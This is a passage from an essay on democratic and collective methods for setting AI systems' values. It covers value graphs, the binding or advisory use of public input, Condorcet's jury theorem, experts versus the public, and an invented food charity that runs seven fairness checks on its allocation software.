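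Other participants then read a story about somebody who used to act on one value in this situation and now acts on another, and say whether the person has become wiser. If they agree that the person has, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values with the strongest support from these arrows guide the answer. A value can therefore guide the answer even if few people started with it, as long as people who held other values recognise it as an improvement.

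Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't ranked highest. On abortion, values from women who had sought such advice themselves often ranked highest, though nobody had declared these women experts. But a language model wrote the stories, and a persuasive story can make almost any change in values sound like growth. The researchers didn't train a model on the graph, and no company had agreed to follow it.

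### Whether the results should bind

Revel and Pénigaud argue that outputs of this kind should inform decisions and never settle them. There is no collective will waiting for a sufficiently good instrument to measure it, in their view, because different reasonable procedures give different answers. A summary of what people want is useful as long as they can look at it, disagree and say that it has misrepresented them. Once it binds them, they lose that chance. Revel and Pénigaud give three main reasons against binding use:

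- People can consent to a procedure only if they understand it. Everyone can see how a show of hands works, but nobody can check whether a language model gave equal weight to 10,000 written opinions.
- Citizens need somebody who will answer for a decision. A language model can produce a plausible justification for any result, including the opposite one, and loses nothing if it is wrong.
- If people come to regard the system as wiser than themselves, they will stop questioning it, and a community that no longer questions its decisions isn't governing itself.

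These are strong reasons against letting a model's summary become law when the alternative is a parliament that voters can remove. They are less convincing when the alternative is a company. OpenAI's participants couldn't vote out the people who rejected their proposals, and Anthropic's couldn't insist that Claude follow the constitution they had helped to write. Revel and Pénigaud themselves warn against using such exercises to justify decisions after the fact. An advisory result makes this easier, because the sponsor can publicise the advice it likes and ignore the rest. Some theorists also hold that discussion isn't deliberation unless it ends in a decision, because people think harder when something depends on the outcome.

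Community Notes shows that binding use can work on a small scale. The algorithm's scores, not an editor, determine which notes appear. The stakes are limited, because a note adds information without removing the post, and the note's status can change for two weeks. X also publishes the code and the ratings, which let Laprevotte find faults in the algorithm. Even so, few users could explain the formula, and the ratings bind X only as long as it chooses, since it can change the formula at any time.

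Binding a company to public input also has drawbacks. If OpenAI had been obliged to adopt what its participants preferred, about 1,000 people would have decided how an assistant may be used for political persuasion in countries where none of them lived. A sample that small can represent a population's opinions reasonably well, but the population did not choose those people to act on its behalf. The company could avoid this problem with a weaker obligation, promising in advance to either adopt each proposal or publish its reasons for refusing. It would still make the final decision, but inconvenient results would be harder to ignore.

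A language model could instead draft a rule that a divided community might accept, and the community could then vote on it in an ordinary ballot. Voters would understand how the votes are counted, and the rule's authority would come from them, not from the model. This answers most of Revel and Pénigaud's objections, but whoever runs the model would still control which drafts reach the ballot, much as the reward models do in the Habermas Machine.

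## Checking group decisions against what is right

A community can adopt a bad rule in an ordinary ballot, even when every voter understands how the votes are counted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore separate the procedure that combines people's answers from the standard of rightness it ought to serve. In a criminal trial, the procedure is the jurors' vote and the standard is whether the accused committed the crime. Jurors can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, and recounting their votes would not reveal the mistake.

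Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine developers asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Averaging the answers is a sensible way to estimate how much users would enjoy the model, but a poor way to decide whether it should write the stories, because copyright holders have a claim too. Developers could give them a veto. Ratings of harm raise a similar problem. If most raters don't notice antisemitic tropes, a system trained on the majority's ratings won't learn to flag them. Developers could recruit more raters from the groups that such content targets, who probably know more about its effects, or give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

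Each of these remedies changes the procedure to better serve a standard, so people need a standard before they can choose a remedy. Neuman (2026) writes in *Justice After Identity* that training a model to win raters' approval aligns it with that procedure, and not necessarily with justice.

### What could make a decision right

The most obvious standard is the correct moral answer, if there is one. Gabriel doubts that any current theory captures the whole truth about morality, since each of the main Western theories has very counterintuitive results in some cases or leaves too many questions unanswered. Even someone who found the truth could not expect to convince everyone by evidence and argument. Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful system would therefore impose it on people with reasonable objections. This is a good argument against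 letting anyone enforce their own moral theory, but it doesn't show that moral questions lack correct answers.

Another standard is what people would accept after reflection, once they knew the facts and had resolved the conflicts between their principles and their verdicts on particular cases. This works well against prejudices that depend on ignorance. But nobody can observe the result of reflection that hasn't happened, and two careful people may reflect for years and still disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, which takes far less effort than real negotiation. But whoever works out the hypothetical agreement can easily read their own views into it.

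In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that developers must be able to justify a system's operation to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about what is valuable. Telling a system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, doesn't meet this requirement and gives too little guidance when several parties are involved. They propose aligning systems with principles that come out of fair processes.

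People's claims can also differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, applies the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for making algorithmic decisions partly random. Suppose one pantry's claim to donated food is three times as strong as another's. If the stronger claim always wins, the first pantry gets all of the next 40 donations. A lottery weighted three to one would give it about 30 and the other about 10. The lottery gives the pantry with the weaker claim a share, but it sometimes sends food where people need it less.

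Legitimacy is a separate standard, because it concerns whether the people who made a decision had the right to make it. An elected council can legitimately put a bus station in a bad place. A charity's director who ignores the members' vote and sends bread to the hungriest families may do the right thing without the authority to do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that where a system exercises power over people, its standards should be legitimate and also ones that nobody could reasonably reject.

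### When majorities find the right answer

If majorities usually find the right answer, following one would also be a good way to meet the standard. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, made this idea precise in 1785. Suppose voters face a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter picks the correct answer with probability p, and the voters' mistakes are independent. His jury theorem shows that as the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches one if p is above one half and zero if p is below one half.

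| Each voter is right | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 57% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 45% of the time | 43% | 16% | 0.1% |

With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, we expect about 56 correct votes, and 51 are enough for a correct majority. Luck typically moves the total up or down by about 5, so the majority is wrong about one time in six.

Shared errors can remove most of this advantage. Suppose the 101 voters take their opinions from three newspapers, each right 55% of the time, and no paper has more than half of the readers. The vote then reflects only three independent opinions, and the majority is right 57% of the time.

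A prejudice shared by all voters can make the majority wrong however many people vote. Suppose each voter has a 65% chance of being right on three-quarters of the questions, but only a 25% chance on the rest, where the prejudice misleads them. Their average accuracy is still 55%. The majority is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong where the prejudice applies, so it is right about 75% of the time overall. Adding a million voters would not raise that figure. Virtual democracy has the same weakness when every voter's model lacks the same fact.

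Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, note that real voters almost never meet the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem. Weaker versions of the theorem exist, but anyone relying on one must show that its conditions hold in the case at hand.

The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. "Which pantry will run out of bread first?" has one, but "Should hunger count for more than the drivers' time?" may not, and if it doesn't, voters can't be "right 55% of the time". This assumption is awkward for many supporters of public decisions on AI, who often start by doubting whether moral questions have correct answers. Even someone who is sure they do can't measure p without a list of the answers. Neuman points out that a population may strongly support a discriminatory policy, which doesn't make the policy just.

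### Experts or everyone

Steingrüber and Baum compare two ways of choosing the rules for an AI system. In a democratic approach, the people affected by the system decide. In an epistocratic approach, developers rely on moral theories or on experts on moral questions.

Common training methods don't settle which approach a developer has taken. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that crowdsourced judgements, RLHF and written constitutions neither justify a system's answers to controversial moral questions nor make them legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these methods put rules into a system after somebody has chosen them. Both a constitution and the instructions for raters can come from a philosopher or a referendum. They are right, but training also involves many choices that no written rule covers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*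 (2025) compares raters to judges, who must interpret vague principles and decide which takes priority when two conflict. Unlike judges, raters do this with hardly any scrutiny, so they in effect make some of the rules.

Part of the case for democracy is that it may produce better decisions. People may know better than experts what is good for them, and experts may have biases that hurt groups they don't belong to. But people sometimes vote against their own interests, and the jury theorem can support either side. If everyone judges independently, a majority of nine experts who are each right 70% of the time will be right about 90% of the time. That is more often than a majority of 101 members of the public who are each right 55% of the time, but less often than a majority of 1,001. Nobody has measured these rates for moral questions, so the theorem can't show whether experts or the public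 would decide better.

The rest of the case concerns coercion. Suppose an assistant refuses to buy meat because its developer's rules forbid it. The user is living under somebody else's values. Supporters of democracy can argue that only a public decision would make this acceptable, and Steingrüber and Baum find that the argument needs four claims:

1. A developer can coerce users through the rules it builds into a system.
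2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic decision about the rules would justify it.
4. Experts have no way to prevent or justify it themselves.

Whether an assistant's refusal to buy meat is coercive depends on what else the user can do. A user who can easily buy the meat elsewhere or switch to another assistant is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan shop. The refusal would be coercive if everybody had to shop through that one assistant.

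Democrats support the second claim by arguing that coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it, and that developers can't justify it by pointing to the correct moral rules because it is uncertain what those rules are. The argument is in some tension with itself, since it relies on one moral judgement while stressing how uncertain moral judgements are. It seems reasonable for democrats to answer that we are more certain that coercion needs a justification than we are about most other moral questions.

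One problem with the third claim is that before a vote can be held, there must be rules about who takes part and how to count the votes, and some people may reasonably reject those rules. A second vote to settle them would need its own rules. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to regulate a system, and whoever fills the gaps would again be imposing values on others.

Experts could answer the fourth claim by making several systems with different rules available, so that nobody has to use any one of them. They could also use a method for acting under moral uncertainty. One such method, from the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, weights each moral theory's score for an option by how likely the theory is to be true. Suppose a panel gives a 60% probability to a theory that scores option A at 10 and option B at 8, and 40% to a theory that scores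 A at 0 and B at 9. A's expected score is 6 and B's is 8.4, so the panel picks B, although the theory it finds more likely favours A. Gabriel objects that people who assign different probabilities would still need convincing.

The experts' best reply is therefore to offer people a choice of systems. This works well for personal assistants, as long as the companies don't all train them to follow the same rules. The democrats' best reply is that a choice of systems doesn't help people who are bound by a shared decision. A pantry that loses a delivery can't switch to another allocator, and neither can a patient on the only waiting list for a kidney. The coercion argument applies much more strongly to these systems than to an assistant that won't order steak.

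Steingrüber and Baum conclude that either approach alone may not be sufficient, and favour combining them, with safeguards against monopolies. They divide a decision into finding the relevant reasons, judging how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict. For example, the public could list the reasons, and experts could add any the public had missed. In the food case, a safety inspector could say which pantries can store milk, while drivers, pantries and clients could decide how much a long drive should count against need. Steingrüber and Baum leave open the hard part, which is deciding who should answer which question.

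### Seven checks on one delivery

Whoever sets the rules, somebody can test the decisions that result. The charity in this example is imaginary, and all its numbers are invented.

A bakery offers the charity 300 loaves, which could go to Park Street pantry, two miles away, or Mill Lane pantry, nine miles away in a poorer neighbourhood. The charity's software predicts that 62 of its 100 members would vote for Park Street, and recommends sending the bread there.

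Staff can begin by asking all 100 members to judge the case before seeing the recommendation, then comparing these fresh verdicts with the software's prediction. Sixty choose Park Street, and the software predicted 90 of the 100 verdicts correctly. That is good, considering that people in the kidney studies often changed their own answers to hard cases. The fresh verdicts have to concern the donations the charity handles now. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) shows that an audit of a model's existing answers can miss failures if the model answers differently in use. Similarly, tests on summer vegetables might reveal little about how well the software predicts verdicts on bread in December. Even a perfect match would show only that the software predicts the members' verdicts, and the members may be wrong.

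Breaking the results down by subgroup shows where the majority comes from.

| Group | Members | Chose Park Street | Votes misread by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 50 | 40 | 3 |
| Donors | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Pantry staff | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Charity staff | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The software misreads a quarter of the pantry staff, which the overall figure of 90% did not show. Park Street wins only because drivers have half of the votes. Everyone else favours Mill Lane by 30 to 20, and the people who will eat the bread have no vote.

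Staff then look at who gets the food. Pantries in the poorest neighbourhoods serve 40% of the charity's clients but received 22% of last quarter's food. Staff need a baseline to call this unfair, as Neuman argues is true of bias in general. Equal food per client would give these pantries 40%. If their clients need twice as much as others, food in proportion to need would give them 57%. No allocation can meet both targets, but 22% is well below both. Gabriel, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, argues that justice requires particular attention to how such systems affect the worst off. A breakdown by neighbourhood can still miss people whom nobody thought to count separately, such as clients too ill to collect their food.

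A consistency check asks whether the software treats like cases alike. Neuman suggests swapping the identity labels in a case while leaving the material circumstances unchanged. A church runs Park Street and a mosque runs Mill Lane, so staff swap the two labels in the records of 200 recent donations and run the software again. No recommendation changes, which is reassuring about religious bias, but software that always chose the nearest pantry would also pass. The check also depends on which differences count as relevant. A weighted lottery or a rule that lets groups take turns would fail it, though there are fairness reasons for using either.

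The charity can also test conditions that it has written down. Social choice theorists usually ask whether a voting rule always meets a condition. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose counting how often an AI system violates it. One condition is that taking part should never leave a person with a result they like less than if they had stayed out. To test this, staff remove each member in turn from each of the 200 donations and find no violations in 20,000 trials.

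Another condition is that a group with 40% of the members should be able to determine about 40% of the decisions. In all 200 donations the nearest pantry was not the neediest, and the same 40 members favoured the neediest every time. They got their way in 10 cases rather than the proportional 80, so the software fails this test badly. But such tests cover only the conditions on the list, and a useless system can easily meet some of them. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a system that treats everybody equally by ignoring them all.

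Next, the charity compares the vote with members' verdicts after deliberation. It picks 30 members at random, gives them the delivery records and has them discuss the case for an afternoon. Support for Park Street falls from 18 to 11. The records show that Park Street threw away a third of last Friday's bread, which few members knew and none of the models included. The check has found a judgement that rested on missing information, but it relies on the organisers to choose good information. Because only 30 people took part, support in the full membership after the same discussion could also still be close to half. The charity can't spend an afternoon on every donation, but it can add recent waste to the facts that the software considers.

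Some limits should hold whatever people vote for. Gabriel argues that technology may need built-in constraints against oppressive or harmful practices, even where most of a society supports them, and he bases the content of these constraints on human rights. Rights against violence have wide support but cover few decisions. Rights to goods such as food would give more guidance, but fewer people agree on them. The charity's modest limit of this kind is that no pantry should go more than 14 days without a delivery. Mill Lane last received bread 16 days ago, so under this rule the loaves go there.

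The rule blocks the vote only if bread is what counts, because Mill Lane also received a crate of onions nine days ago. Razeghi's main point is that general principles rarely settle how they should be applied, so somebody has to interpret this one. The charity's manager decides that one crate of onions for 120 families is not a delivery. A limit also has no effect until somebody crosses it, so the rule would have let the vote stand three days earlier.

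Finally, the people affected can appeal. The charity tells both pantries what it decided and why. Park Street's manager replies that the bread was wasted because a freezer broke down, and that an engineer has since repaired it. The fact that changed the members' minds is out of date, so the charity corrects its records, but the bread still goes to Mill Lane because of the 14-day rule. Appeals can reveal errors that everyone else missed, including errors in the other checks, but only if people know about a decision and have time to contest it. A family that never heard about the bread won't complain, so a lack of appeals is weak evidence that a system is fair. And since bread soon goes stale, a successful appeal will mostly help with the next delivery.

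If the charity had stopped after the fresh verdicts, it would have sent the bread to Park Street and recorded 90% accuracy. None of the later checks proves that Mill Lane was the right choice. Someone could accept every finding and still disagree because they think the charity will lose its drivers if it keeps sending them nine miles, but they would now have to defend the 22% share and the 16-day gap.

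### Who should hold the power to check

The charity's managers chose the subgroups, the fairness conditions and the records for the discussion, and decided what counts as a delivery. A company that audits its own assistant has the same freedom. The value of the checks therefore depends on who runs them and whether anyone has to act on the results.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes six levels of public power over a decision. It defines a democratic process as one that treats participants as equals at an essential stage. Its example is a set of rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people.

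| Level | What the public process does | Who sets the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company |
| 1 | Gives advice | The company, after interpreting the public's recommendations |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision | The public, unless the company amends or vetoes the rules in a way fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The public, within what is feasible |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically | The public, whenever a condition agreed in advance applies, such as plans to deploy a new model |
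| 5 | Also governs the process itself | Public bodies that check one another and decide when and how to revise the rules |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution at about level 1. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the resulting model's good test results as a sign that alignment can become more democratic. The results suggest that public input need not make a model worse, but they measure only how the model behaved. Anthropic would have kept all of its power whatever the tests had shown. OpenAI's exercise also fits level 1, since the company decided which proposals to adopt.

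One organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. On X, raters determine which Community Notes appear, but the company alone controls the formula that combines their ratings. The food charity could let members advise on how much distance should count, while giving a panel of clients and pantry staff binding power over appeals.

A higher level isn't always better, because a binding process commits everyone to a poor decision if participants are badly informed or unrepresentative. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, including whether outsiders can understand it and it withstands manipulation. They ask whether the company can bind itself, technically or legally, and whether the public knows about and trusts the process.

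Ovadya and colleagues do not specify which decisions the public should make. Bachmann and colleagues find that the public could have a say throughout development. People could decide whether to use AI for a task at all, which data to collect, how to label it, what to train the system to maximise and when the system is good enough to deploy. For the food charity, this would mean asking clients and drivers whether they want software to allocate food before asking them to compare pantries.

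Bachmann and colleagues also want the public to agree on pass marks before development begins, because a company that sets the mark after seeing the results can pass anything. Suppose five groups propose the largest acceptable gap between pantries' error rates, and answer 2, 5, 5, 10 and 50 percentage points. The mean is 14.4, and the last group could raise it by naming a larger number. The median is 5, and it stays at 5 however far that group exaggerates. Bachmann and colleagues recommend procedures based on the median for this reason. They add that people may still disagree about whether a finished system has met the mark, so that question may also need a collective decision.

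Some groups should have more influence than others on a particular question, but developers could use unequal weights to weaken a group they find inconvenient. Bachmann and colleagues would also leave the choice of weights to a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, but this leaves open who votes in that process. Their framework has no measured results yet, and it leaves the monitoring of deployed systems to other institutions. They also accept that democratic control doesn't guarantee good outcomes, so a public body's decisions need the same checks as a company's.

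A reasonable division would give the public binding power over the pass marks, let outside experts run the tests, and have an independent body hear appeals. Few companies are likely to accept this arrangement voluntarily. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), AI companies have explored democratic methods of alignment but not meaningfully adopted them, and have no strong incentive to share control. The survey adds that large investors and suppliers of computing power have been able to push AI companies towards profit even when those companies had set up unusual governance structures to protect a social mission.
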